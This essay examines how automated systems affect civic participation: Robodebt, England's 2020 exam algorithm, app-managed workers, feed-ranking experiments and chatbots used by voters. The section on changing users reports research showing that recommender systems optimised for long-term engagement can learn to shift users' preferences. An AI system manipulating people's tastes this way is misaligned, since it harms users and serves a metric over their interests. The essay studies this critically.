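Some give up, but automated decisions have also provoked effective protests. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a faulty calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients, and it continued despite three years of public criticism. England's government abandoned an exam-grading algorithm four days after students received their results.

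To contest a decision, people have to suspect that it is wrong, learn how the institution made it, and reach someone who can change it. A software-generated letter may give no reasons and name no author, and the staff who answer the phone may not know the reasons either. Fearon (2019) reports in *Robo-debt offers lessons for closing AI gaps in public administration* that Terry Carney, a law professor at the University of Sydney, counted the lack of intelligible reasons and the barriers to quick review among the main problems with Robodebt.

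Each case also looks like a private problem. If one error produces 10,000 false demands, each recipient sees only their own letter, and may find it easier to believe that they filled in a form wrongly than that the government miscalculated.

### What people learn from dealing with the state

One bad experience could also make people less willing to speak up about other things. The political scientist Joe Soss argued in *Lessons of welfare* (1999) that clients treat their welfare office as evidence of how government works in general. They learn there whether asserting themselves is worthwhile, and take that belief into politics.

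Bruch, Ferree and Soss tested this idea in *From Policy to Polity*, a 2009 working paper that became an article in the American Sociological Review in 2010. They studied 7,529 parents of young children in large American cities and compared three programmes for people on low incomes. In cash welfare, caseworkers had wide discretion to set obligations and impose penalties. Head Start, a preschool programme, invited parents to sit on local councils. Public housing officials applied formal rules and had little contact with tenants.

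After controlling for education, income, hardship, drug and alcohol abuse, criminal convictions and other factors, the researchers found that parents on cash welfare had 13 percent lower odds of voting and 16 percent lower odds of taking part in a civic group. Head Start parents had 23 percent higher odds of taking part in a civic group. Public housing made no detectable difference. A 13 percent fall in the odds lowers a 50 percent chance of voting only to about 46 percent.

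Cash welfare was associated with 31 percent lower odds of civic participation in states with strict work requirements, time limits and penalties, but made no detectable difference in more lenient states. This makes it less likely that the results simply reflect the kind of person who claims welfare, though strict and lenient states may differ in other ways. The voting result is also weakened by its timing. It concerns the election of November 2000, but the researchers counted welfare receipt from interviews that continued until about 2003, so some parents may have gone on welfare only after the election.

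Bruch and her colleagues also relied on earlier interview studies to infer what people had learned, because their own data didn't record it. The welfare scholar Frances Fox Piven told the Stanford Social Innovation Review, in *Receiving aid, receiving respect*, that people draw on other parts of their lives too and "are not just putty shaped by institutions".

All of this research concerns programmes run by people, not software. An automated system that applies the same rules to everyone and rarely requires interviews most resembles public housing, which had no detectable effect. A system that accuses people and penalises them for not answering is closer to strict cash welfare. The research therefore gives some reason to think that treating claimants as suspects discourages them from taking part in public life, but little reason to think that replacing caseworkers with software would do so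 by itself.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australians on unemployment or student benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on what they earned in that fortnight. Robodebt's software divided the tax office's annual income figure by the number of fortnights and treated the average as the person's income in each one. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the later public inquiry, explains that this method assumed steady earnings all year. Many recipients had irregular work, and students often changed from study to work partway through the tax year.

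Suppose a student receives A$500 a fortnight for half the tax year while earning nothing, then leaves benefits for a job that pays her A$26,000 over the other half. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The software spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, she seems to have been entitled to only A$75 a fortnight. The demand would be for A$5,525. (These benefit rules are simplified and the amounts are invented.)

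Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch between tax and benefit records as a reason to look further, and only 7 percent of mismatches led to a debt (Carney, *Robo-Debt Illegality*, 2018). Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove that they had not been overpaid. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024), so many people needed payslips from employers they had left years before. In the run-up to Christmas 2016, the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week (LSJ, *Crude, cruel and unlawful*).

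### Why so many people paid

The government pursued 433,000 people and wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). The table compares these figures with two signs of resistance: the number of rulings on averaged debts by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, and the number of people who registered for the compensation a court approved in 2026.

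| Outcome | Number | As a share of people pursued |
|---|---|---|
| People who repaid at least some money | 381,000 | 88% |
| Tribunal rulings on averaged debts | 545 | 0.1% |
| People registered for compensation in 2026 | about 125,000 | 29% |

Not all of the 88 percent gave in. Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from the failures of Robodebt* describes some clients whose payments the benefits agency, Centrelink, had docked without their knowledge, and others who had dealt with debt collectors. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that private collection agencies had an incentive to mention every enforcement power Centrelink had. It also reports that some people could not answer the letters because of disability or distress, while others did not know about the debt or no longer had the payslips.

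Some people may have sensibly decided not to go to court because it would have cost much more than the debt, which averaged A$2,184 according to LSJ's *Bringing robo-debts before the law*. One former recipient told Victoria Legal Aid that she was privileged to have a job when her debt arrived, and that many people still on benefits were "powerless to do anything about it". People could have given up for any of these reasons without having lost a skill.

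The few people who reached the tribunal usually did well. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114, so people won this point 79 percent of the time. People with good evidence were probably more likely to appeal, so those who didn't appeal might have won less often. These wins did little for anyone else. Austaxpolicy explains that the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and that Centrelink never took its defeats to the second level for a fuller legal test. Someone who opened a letter in 2018 had no easy way to learn that the tribunal had been rejecting similar debts since 2016.

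### How the scheme ended

Volunteers reduced this isolation with #NotMyDebt, a website where people could describe their debts anonymously. Anonymity mattered because in 2017 the government gave a journalist personal details about Andie Fox, a writer who had criticised Centrelink in the press. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, recommended improvements in April 2017. Two months later a Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme, but the government continued it.

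Litigation finally stopped Robodebt. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took Madeleine Masterton's case to the Federal Court in February 2019. The department wiped her debt after she sued, which left the court little reason to rule on whether the scheme was lawful. The service then brought a second case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the department stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, and the Amato case established that Robodebt was unlawful.

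The law firm Gordon Legal had meanwhile started a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected, which made it worthwhile to litigate debts too small to fight individually. The government settled in 2020. According to *Robodebt class action settlement approved* (Doraisamy, 2021), the government refunded A$751 million, dropped claims to about another A$1 billion and paid A$112 million in compensation to nearly 400,000 people, about A$280 each, without admitting liability.

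The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that a new government set up in 2022, then exposed what ministers and officials had known. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides. Several of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would make cases less private and decisions easier to contest. These include a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, explanations in plain language, business rules that independent experts could inspect, and publication of important first-level tribunal decisions. The government accepted all the commission's formal recommendations in full or in principle.

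The inquiry's evidence also allowed the claimants to reopen the settlement. Justice Beach approved a new one on 23 June 2026 (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). The registered claimants will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). In September the government announced a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests. Victims should receive the payments before the end of 2026 (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The class action's funder has gone to an appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

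A small number of claimants, volunteers, lawyers, tribunal members and journalists made this succeed, and most victims benefited without having to do anything. This is encouraging because a society can apparently correct an automated system even if most of the people it harms stay passive. But the correction took years, and the people who worked for it had skills and money that most recipients lacked.

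### Four days in August 2020

When the pandemic forced England to cancel its A-level exams, which largely decide university admission, the exam regulator Ofqual asked teachers to predict each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. Its algorithm based each school's grades mainly on those of its earlier students, adjusted for the ability of the current group, and then assigned the grades by rank. An excellent student at a school with poor past results could therefore get a lower grade than their teacher had predicted. For very small classes, the algorithm used teachers' predictions instead, which tended to help private schools.

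When students received their results on 13 August, the algorithm had lowered nearly 40 percent of teachers' grades. Students protested outside the Department for Education and elsewhere, and some prepared legal challenges. On 17 August the government let students keep the teacher's grade if it was higher than the algorithm's.

The A-level students whose grades were lowered all found out on the same morning, whereas Robodebt letters arrived over several years. The students already knew one another from school and had no reason to be ashamed of a grade set by a formula. Benefit recipients rarely meet as a group, and the letters accused them of taking money they weren't entitled to. Journalists cover A-level results every August, so the students already had publicity.

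Each student could also learn what grade their teacher had predicted, an advantage that gets less attention. They could see that the algorithm had treated them worse without understanding the statistics, and they could all agree on the demand to "use the teachers' grades". Robodebt victims had to reconstruct the correct figure from old payslips.

Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, and the governments' incentives also differed. University places depended on the grades, so ministers had to decide within days, and Scotland had already reversed its own downgrades that week. Universities had to find more places, but giving way cost the government relatively little, while ending Robodebt meant giving up large expected savings. The students' parents also included many voters whom ministers wanted to keep, so ministers might have reversed the downgrades even without a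 march.

### Workers managed by an app

Drivers and couriers who work through apps are in between. They have a shared identity and a common opponent, but no common workplace, and the app may change their pay or close their accounts at different times. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research, describes how employers use algorithms to direct, evaluate and discipline workers, often in ways they can't inspect. It calls workers' resistance "algoactivism", which includes individual acts, such as ignoring a recommendation or gaming the rating system, and collective ones, such as online forums, unions, public campaigns about fairness, and lawsuits.

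Individual resistance can be a way of adapting that leaves the system unchanged. In *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Hatim Rahman studied a freelancing platform that rated workers with a secret formula. Some freelancers put their considerable skill into experiments to find out what raised their scores, while others limited their activity on the platform to protect their scores.

Contact among workers seems to help them organise. Michael Maffie, in *The Role of Digital Communities in Organizing Gig Workers* (2020), surveyed ride-hailing drivers and found that those who interacted more with other drivers online were more interested in unions. The survey can't establish that contact caused the interest, because drivers who are already angry may seek out other drivers online.

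Workers under more automated management do not always protest less. Ya-Wen Lei's *Delivering Solidarity* (2021) compared Chinese food couriers who worked under local station managers with couriers who dealt mainly with an app. The app-based couriers were more inclined to strike, partly because station managers could deal with complaints before they spread, whereas app-based couriers had to turn to one another for help. This is the opposite of what the argument about invisible authors predicts, although the two groups also differed in their contracts and pay.

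Courts have helped workers get explanations that apps withhold. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. It found that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic and that the drivers were entitled to information about the decisions. Unions and campaigners had supported the case, as legal aid lawyers had supported Masterton and Amato.

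### The people who leave no record

Researchers at the University of Leeds and their colleagues used news reports to count more than a thousand protests by platform workers around the world between 2017 and mid-2020, and found that pay was the most common cause. The count omits drivers who earn less after an update and quit, as well as small strikes that no reporter noticed. It therefore cannot be used to calculate a rate of resistance, and it probably makes platform workers look more rebellious than they are.

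Robodebt left better records than most schemes, but they are still hard to interpret. More than two-thirds of the people pursued had not registered for the 2026 compensation. Some may have given up on the government, while others may have died, moved, missed the notice or decided that the sum was too small. The compensation may also not cover exactly the same people. Voter turnout would not help much either, because voting is compulsory in Australia.

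The letters went out in stages, which allows a better test. Researchers could compare people who received a demand early with similar people who received one months later, and check whether the first group became less likely to claim benefits they were entitled to, appeal other decisions or contact a member of parliament. If the order of the letters was unrelated to how active people already were, a gap between the groups would measure how many had given up because of the demands.

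## Do recommendation feeds make people politically inactive?

The experiments so far suggest that recommendation feeds mostly don't make people politically inactive, at least in the short term. People who stay off Facebook take part in politics slightly less than before, and social networks have helped to get people to vote and protest. The evidence that feeds can change users' opinions is stronger. But the main experiments lasted between five weeks and three months, while many people have used these feeds for a decade or more.

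The worry about feeds combines three outcomes: what people think about issues such as immigration, how much they take part in politics (by voting, donating, protesting or arguing with a neighbour), and whether they choose for themselves what to see. These can change separately. For example, a user may move to the right and become more active, or stop going to meetings without changing any opinions.

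### How the ranking works

When a user opens the app, the software collects posts from accounts the user follows and often from accounts they don't. It then ranks the posts by the weighted sum of predicted reactions described earlier.

Suppose a recommendation feed could show a user either a tenants' association's notice of a meeting about rents or a clip of a politician insulting a rival.

| Action | Weight | Chance for the meeting notice | Chance for the clip |
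|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 8% | 4% |
| Comment | 15 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Reshare | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| **Total score** | | **0.255** | **0.59** |

The clip comes first because the company gives comments a high weight and the insult provokes them. If the company cut the weight of a comment from 15 to 1, the notice would come first, with a score of 0.185 against the clip's 0.17, even though the user would be as likely to respond to each post as before. A chronological feed would put the newer post first.

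Ranking by engagement doesn't necessarily push political posts down, though. If the notice had started a long argument about rents, the same formula would have put it at the top.

### When a system gains by changing its users

The example takes the user's tastes as fixed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe how software trained to maximise engagement over a long period can change those tastes, even if nobody at the company intended it to. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because there is more content for them or because people who have them respond more strongly, so the system can get more engagement by moving users towards the easier ones.

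Suppose a woman who likes local news responds to five posts per session when her feed shows it. If the feed shows her celebrity quarrels instead, she responds to only two posts in each of the first three sessions, but then comes to like them and responds to nine per session. Over ten sessions, local news brings 50 responses and quarrels bring 69. Software trained to maximise responses in the next session alone would keep showing her local news, while software trained to maximise the ten-session total would learn to show her quarrels.

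Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. A system trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one trained for immediate engagement. When they valued the same items by the users' initial tastes, the long-term system scored −0.08 and the short-term system 1.99, so the long-term system's users became absorbed in things they would not originally have cared for. The short-term system also shifted users' tastes, but less.

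The researchers then penalised the long-term system for moving users away from their original tastes and from the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random content. Engagement fell to 5.28, but the value measured by users' original tastes rose to 6.21.

This shows that the incentive exists, but not that real platforms act on it. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a set-up in which the system would act on the incentive, and they noted that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation happens in practice. The theory doesn't predict passivity either. If angry activists are a platform's most engaged users, the same incentive would favour creating more of them.

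### Taking the ranking away

During the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several experiments with outside academics. In one, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), some users got a chronological feed for three months while others kept the usual ranking. The samples were about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023).

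Researchers in the Meta 2020 US election studies hypothesized that a chronological feed would lower political participation, both online and offline, compared with the ranked feed (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). People given the chronological feed did spend much less time on Meta's platforms, moving some of it to TikTok and YouTube, and they liked, commented and reshared less. But their turnout, political knowledge and hostility towards the other party did not differ detectably from those of people with the ranked feed.

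The chronological feed also contained more political posts on both platforms, so Meta's ranking had been showing people less politics than the accounts they followed were posting. This partly supports the idea that feeds reduce people's exposure to politics. However, people who saw more politics for three months did not become detectably more active offline. A presidential election may be a poor time to look for such an effect, because almost everyone hears about it anyway. A feed that hides a council election could make more difference, since many residents might not hear about it otherwise.

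A chronological feed didn't clearly improve the information users saw. On Facebook, it cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains that Meta's ranking demoted sources that repeatedly shared misinformation, which a chronological feed doesn't do.

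Two other Meta experiments changed the feed but kept the ranking. When the researchers removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds, those users knew less about the news, but their political attitudes didn't change. When they cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, they found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect on participation, campaign donations or turnout among the 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users in the experiment.

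### Taking the platform away

Taking people off a platform entirely is a less precise test of ranking, because they also lose their friends' posts, groups and event invitations. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 percent $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before election day. The others got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the comparison covers the remaining five weeks. Daily use in the six-week group fell by about 83 percent relative to the others.

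The researchers then counted how many of six political activities each person reported: attending a protest or rally, giving money to a campaign, signing an online petition, trying to persuade someone how to vote, posting about politics, and talking about politics with someone they knew. Leaving Facebook lowered this score by 0.167 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram lowered it by 0.090. If the scores followed a bell curve, the Facebook effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd.

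Most of the fall in political participation came from fewer political posts and fewer signatures on online petitions. This makes the result less impressive, since people who are off Facebook can't post there. The researchers found no change in turnout in either people's own reports or official voting records, and they could rule out a change of more than about 1.6 percentage points in reported turnout.

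Even so, this is evidence against the claim that feeds make people inactive. If scrolling took time that people would otherwise spend on politics, those who stopped should have participated more. Facebook users in the control group spent about 43 minutes a day on its mobile app. When people stopped using Facebook, about a quarter of that time went to other apps, and their participation score didn't rise. They also reported getting political information slightly less often from all sources combined, including television and news sites.

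People who left Facebook were worse at telling real recent events, such as a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan, from invented ones. The loss was 0.098 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the gap between college graduates and everyone else. But they were also less likely to believe some false stories, including one about millions of fraudulent ballots. The overall effect on telling true stories from false ones was not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested.

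The participants were also more liberal and more interested in civic content than Facebook users in general. Meta invited 10.6 million users to get the final 19,857, all of whom had been willing to give up the platform for money. The researchers weighted the results to correct for these differences, but weighting can't correct for traits they didn't measure.

### Switching an algorithm on

Removing an algorithmic feed from long-standing users might have little effect if it has already influenced them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, therefore tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. In the summer of 2023, X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a "For you" tab, which was ranked by the algorithm and included posts from accounts they didn't follow, and a chronological "Following" tab. The researchers paid active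 American users to stay on one randomly chosen tab for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the experiment.

Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The table compares people who had to switch feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Difference in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
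|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans care about | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change in views, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

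Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Political activists wrote 27 percent of the posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 21.5 percent in the chronological one, while news organisations wrote 11 percent, compared with 27 percent. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, so they would keep seeing those activists' posts if they returned to the chronological feed.

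This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes, but it isn't the only explanation. The people whose algorithm was switched on had earlier chosen the chronological feed, which takes some effort. They were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for such differences, but acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, may play a part.

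Many of these people had also probably seen an algorithmic feed before, since Twitter introduced one in 2016. If the feed's effects last, these people should already have had some of them, and switching the feed on again should have done less. The result makes more sense if the algorithm had changed since they last used it, or if its effects had faded.

Gauthier and colleagues cite deactivation experiments as further support, because removing a platform altogether seems to change political attitudes even when removing the ranking doesn't, but this evidence is weak. Cunningham (2023) re-examined the best-known example, a 2018 experiment that reported less polarisation among people who left Facebook. The effect halved and was no longer statistically significant without a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. In the 2020 experiment,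 leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Trump, but the estimate narrowly missed the researchers' own threshold for significance.

The X experiment provides little evidence about political participation. Gauthier and colleagues report higher engagement with the algorithm, but this refers to people's use of X, and they did not measure turnout, donations or protest. Someone who starts following an activist might go to their rallies, or might feel that reading the posts is enough.

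The X results also differ from the Facebook results, which makes it hard to generalise about feeds. Political posts made up about 50 percent of X's algorithmic feed and 46.5 percent of its chronological one, whereas Meta's ranking had shown people less politics than a chronological feed.

### Getting people to vote and protest

Some of the strongest evidence about social networks and participation concerns mobilisation. During the 2010 congressional elections, Bond and colleagues ran an experiment on Facebook with 61 million users. Some users saw a message encouraging them to vote, with the names and pictures of up to six friends who had said they had voted. Others saw the same encouragement with information about polling places but without the friends. According to *Social networks and voter turnout* (2012), those who saw their friends were 2.08 percent more likely to report having voted.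 In public voting records for a smaller sample, the difference was only 0.39 percent.

Some of the effect also spread to close friends of the people who saw the message. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting, although such messages usually have less effect when campaigns are already urging everyone to vote.

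The gap between 2.08 and 0.39 percent is a reason to be careful with any study that relies on self-reports, including the six activities in the deactivation experiment, and even more careful with stated intentions. Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2026), in *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, put vote reminders into a simulated Facebook feed and report that voting intentions rose by more than 40 percent in some conditions. Real turnout would almost certainly rise far less. The researchers' main concern is that a company could send reminders only to one party's supporters without anyone outside knowing. This risk is real even if the effect is small, because some elections are very close.

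Facebook chose to show people these messages, which has little to do with ranking by engagement. Protest is a better test of what users themselves do with a network. In *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), the economists Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, Russia's dominant social network, and the 2011 wave of protests. Cities already prone to protest might have joined VK sooner, so the economists used a chance difference in how it spread rather than simply comparing cities with many and few users. VK's founder started it while he was a student in St Petersburg, and early users brought in friends from their home towns. Cities that happened to send more students to his university during his years there than before or after therefore tended to have more VK users.

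Cities with more VK users for this reason had more protests, and more people joined them. The network seems to have helped mainly by making protests easier to coordinate. Support for the government rose where VK had spread further, so a social network can make a city friendlier to the government on average while helping its opponents organise. A survey of opinions alone would have missed the second effect. It is less clear whether this applies to today's feeds, since people in 2011 used VK largely to keep up with friends and groups.

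### Who chooses what people see?

A feed could weaken people's habit of deciding what deserves their attention without changing how much they participate in politics. The evidence for this is the weakest. The 76 percent of X users who were on the default feed may not have thought about the choice, or they may have tried both feeds and preferred the default.

People spend more time on algorithmic feeds, which platforms can cite as evidence that people want them, but some social media use may be habit more than choice. Allcott and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook for six weeks. After the payments ended, those who had stayed off spent 23 percent less time on it than the control group, through late December. For Instagram, the difference was 15 percent. They may instead have found other apps they liked, and using those could have become a habit too.

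Participants in the X experiment chose to follow conservative activists, but the algorithm had largely determined which activists they came across. If Carroll and colleagues are right about the incentive, asking users whether they are happy with their feed is not enough, because the feed may have shaped the tastes by which they judge it. A better test would ask people in advance what they want to see, then compare their answers with what they are shown and with what they say they want a year later.

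### Weeks and years

All three Meta feed experiments found effects on hostility between the parties of less than 0.03 standard deviations. Cunningham gives several reasons why the overall effect of social media could still be large. Researchers surveyed attitudes on average about six weeks after changing the feeds, and they changed each participant's feed but not their friends' feeds. The experiments also began after Facebook had sharply reduced partisan content. His rough guess is that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times what the experiments could measure. An effect of 0.02 standard deviations would then become 0.2 to 0.4, compared with a rise of 1.1 in this hostility in the United States over 40 years.

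He nonetheless doubts that social media caused most of that rise. The rise began about 20 years before social media existed, from 1996 to 2012 it was largest among the groups least likely to be online, and other countries show no consistent increase. Voter turnout is also reassuring, since American turnout in 2020 was the highest in more than a century, after over a decade of Facebook. But voting is only one kind of participation, and turnout might have been even higher without feeds.

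Changing one feed at a time is a serious weakness in experiments on collective action. Suppose a tenants' meeting needs eight people to make a decision, and a quarter of the households that see the notice send one person. If the ranking shows the notice to 20 of the 100 households, five people come and the meeting fails. If a chronological feed shows it to 40 households, ten come and the meeting succeeds. An experiment that gave the chronological feed to a single household would raise that household's chance of attending from 5 to 10 percent, but the meeting would still fail. Allcott and colleagues note a similar limit in their deactivation experiment, which can't capture how news organisations might change their coverage if everyone left Facebook.

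The short experiment could also exaggerate how much participation depends on the platform. People who lose Facebook for five weeks may not have time to find other ways of organising, whereas over five years they might join a local mailing list or go back to meetings.

Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the X experiment covers only people who already used X often. Researchers could learn more by giving new users one feed or the other when they open an account and following them for several years. To study collective action, they would need to change the feed for whole towns, which only the platforms could do.

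The platforms also keep changing, so these results may describe software that no longer exists. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment about a year before X's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump, and they note that a platform can alter its algorithm at any time without telling researchers. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, stop demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false, and show people more political content again. In 2020 a chronological feed contained more politics and more misinformation than Meta's ranked one, but after these changes it might not. Some voters have also begun to ask chatbots about politics instead of waiting for news to appear in a feed.

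## Does asking a chatbot leave voters better or worse prepared?

In the trials so far, voters who ask a chatbot about politics end up at least as well informed as those who use a search engine or an official guide. One trial tested participants again a week later without the tool, and the chatbot's advantage had disappeared. None of the trials tested whether people who rely on chatbots get worse at informing themselves. Most trials also used specially built chatbots that drew on vetted documents, while the ordinary chatbots that voters use often make mistakes about elections.

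### How many voters ask, and for what

Estimates of the share of people who ask AI about elections range from 8 to 40 percent. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,273 American adults in October 2026, and 8 percent said they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections, including 11 percent of those under 50 and 4 percent of those 50 and older. Of these users, 76 percent wanted to know where candidates stood, 71 percent wanted to check something they had heard elsewhere, and 40 percent wanted suggestions on how to vote. About 3 percent of American adults were therefore asking for voting suggestions, though this estimate is based on only about 420 chatbot users.

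AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports a much higher figure. In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, a nonpartisan organisation, two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to search for election information. The question covered AI tools in general, and some people may have counted search engines' AI summaries.

British surveys differ in a similar way. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 adults for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* and estimated that 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. In a poll by the think tank Demos, described by Lepper (2026), one in five voters had used an AI service to look up information before the elections of May 2026. The poll counted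 Google's AI summaries as well as chatbots. Erikson estimates that only about one in twenty voters used a chatbot to decide how to vote in the same local elections, so looking things up seems far more common than asking how to vote.

Elections are also only a small part of people's political conversations with AI. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5 percent of users' political messages, and much of this was practical help with public institutions.

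What voters might lose by using a chatbot depends on what they ask it. Someone who asks for a fact, such as the deadline for postal votes, still has to compare the candidates and choose one. Someone who asks for a comparison of two candidates' housing policies still has to decide how much housing matters. Someone who asks whom to vote for only has to accept or reject the answer, so this request comes closest to substituting the chatbot's judgment for the voter's.

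### A chatbot against a search engine

In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, Luettgau and colleagues also report randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines. They then researched two of these topics, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Belief in true claims rose, and belief in false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount in the chatbot group as in the search engine group. This held for all four topics, even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be more persuasive.

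Participants gave the second ratings after their research, so the trial measured what they had learned, not what they could look up. But the sessions were short, and the institute lists long-term effects among the questions for future research. The trial also compared two tools. Search engines already do much of the work of finding sources, so equal results don't show how well either group would manage with only newspapers and leaflets.

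The result seems to conflict with the experiment in Cash and colleagues' review in which people who had learned about a topic from AI gave a friend thinner advice than people who had used Google. The difference may be due to the tests, since participants in the British trial only had to judge claims that the researchers gave them, while those in the other experiment had to write their own advice. Voters need both abilities, because they have to recognise a false claim in a leaflet and may also have to explain to a neighbour why they are voting no.

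### A chatbot against the official voter guide

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested people with a chatbot and later without it. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 Californians and assigned each one of three propositions on that November's ballot, on the minimum wage, rent control, and penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half received the official voter guide on a web page. The others received BallotBot, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini that answered only from the guide, so both groups had the same information in different forms.

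Participants answered five multiple-choice questions with their source open, earning 20 cents for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers on the first pages of the guide, and three required further reading. A week later, 1,169 of the participants answered three questions from the same pool without the guide or the chatbot.

| Share of correct answers | Voter guide | BallotBot |
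|---|---|---|
| Basic questions, source open | 82% | 81% |
| In-depth questions, source open | 76% | 89% |
| Both kinds a week later, no source | 66% | 66% |

With the chatbot, people made fewer than half as many errors on in-depth questions and answered them about seven seconds faster. This is partly because the task was easy with a chatbot. About 35 percent of the messages to BallotBot were survey questions that participants had pasted in, so for those questions the trial tested whether people could copy a question and read the reply.

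Ash and colleagues also report that BallotBot reduced overconfidence. People were highly certain of a wrong in-depth answer 25 percent of the time with the voter guide and 11 percent of the time with the chatbot. But errors fell by about the same proportion, so people with the chatbot may just have had fewer wrong answers to be certain about. Their average confidence did not change. This is still better than the result in Shaw and Nave's experiments, where an assistant that was often wrong made people more confident.

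A week later the two groups scored the same, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The chatbot group's score had fallen further, but only because having the chatbot open had raised its first score. So the later quiz gives no sign that using BallotBot once left people knowing less than reading the guide did, or that it had a lasting benefit.

The study is weak evidence about deskilling because it tested what people remembered about a proposition, not how well they could study a new one. To find out whether relying on a chatbot weakens that skill, researchers would have to take people who had used one for several elections and people who had used the printed guide all along, give both groups an unfamiliar proposition and only the guide, and compare how well they studied it.

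Participants also wrote a short explanation of how they intended to vote, which a language model scored from 1 to 10. The chatbot group's explanations scored 0.17 points lower on average, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. About one person in seven had gone back to their source during the week. Those who returned to BallotBot did better on the quiz than other BallotBot users but did not write significantly better explanations. Those who returned to the voter guide wrote better explanations than other guide users but did not do significantly better on the quiz. This fits the idea that chatbots help people more with recognising facts than with making an argument. But participants chose whether to go back, and Ash and colleagues found that those who returned to BallotBot differed from those who didn't, for example in age and party.

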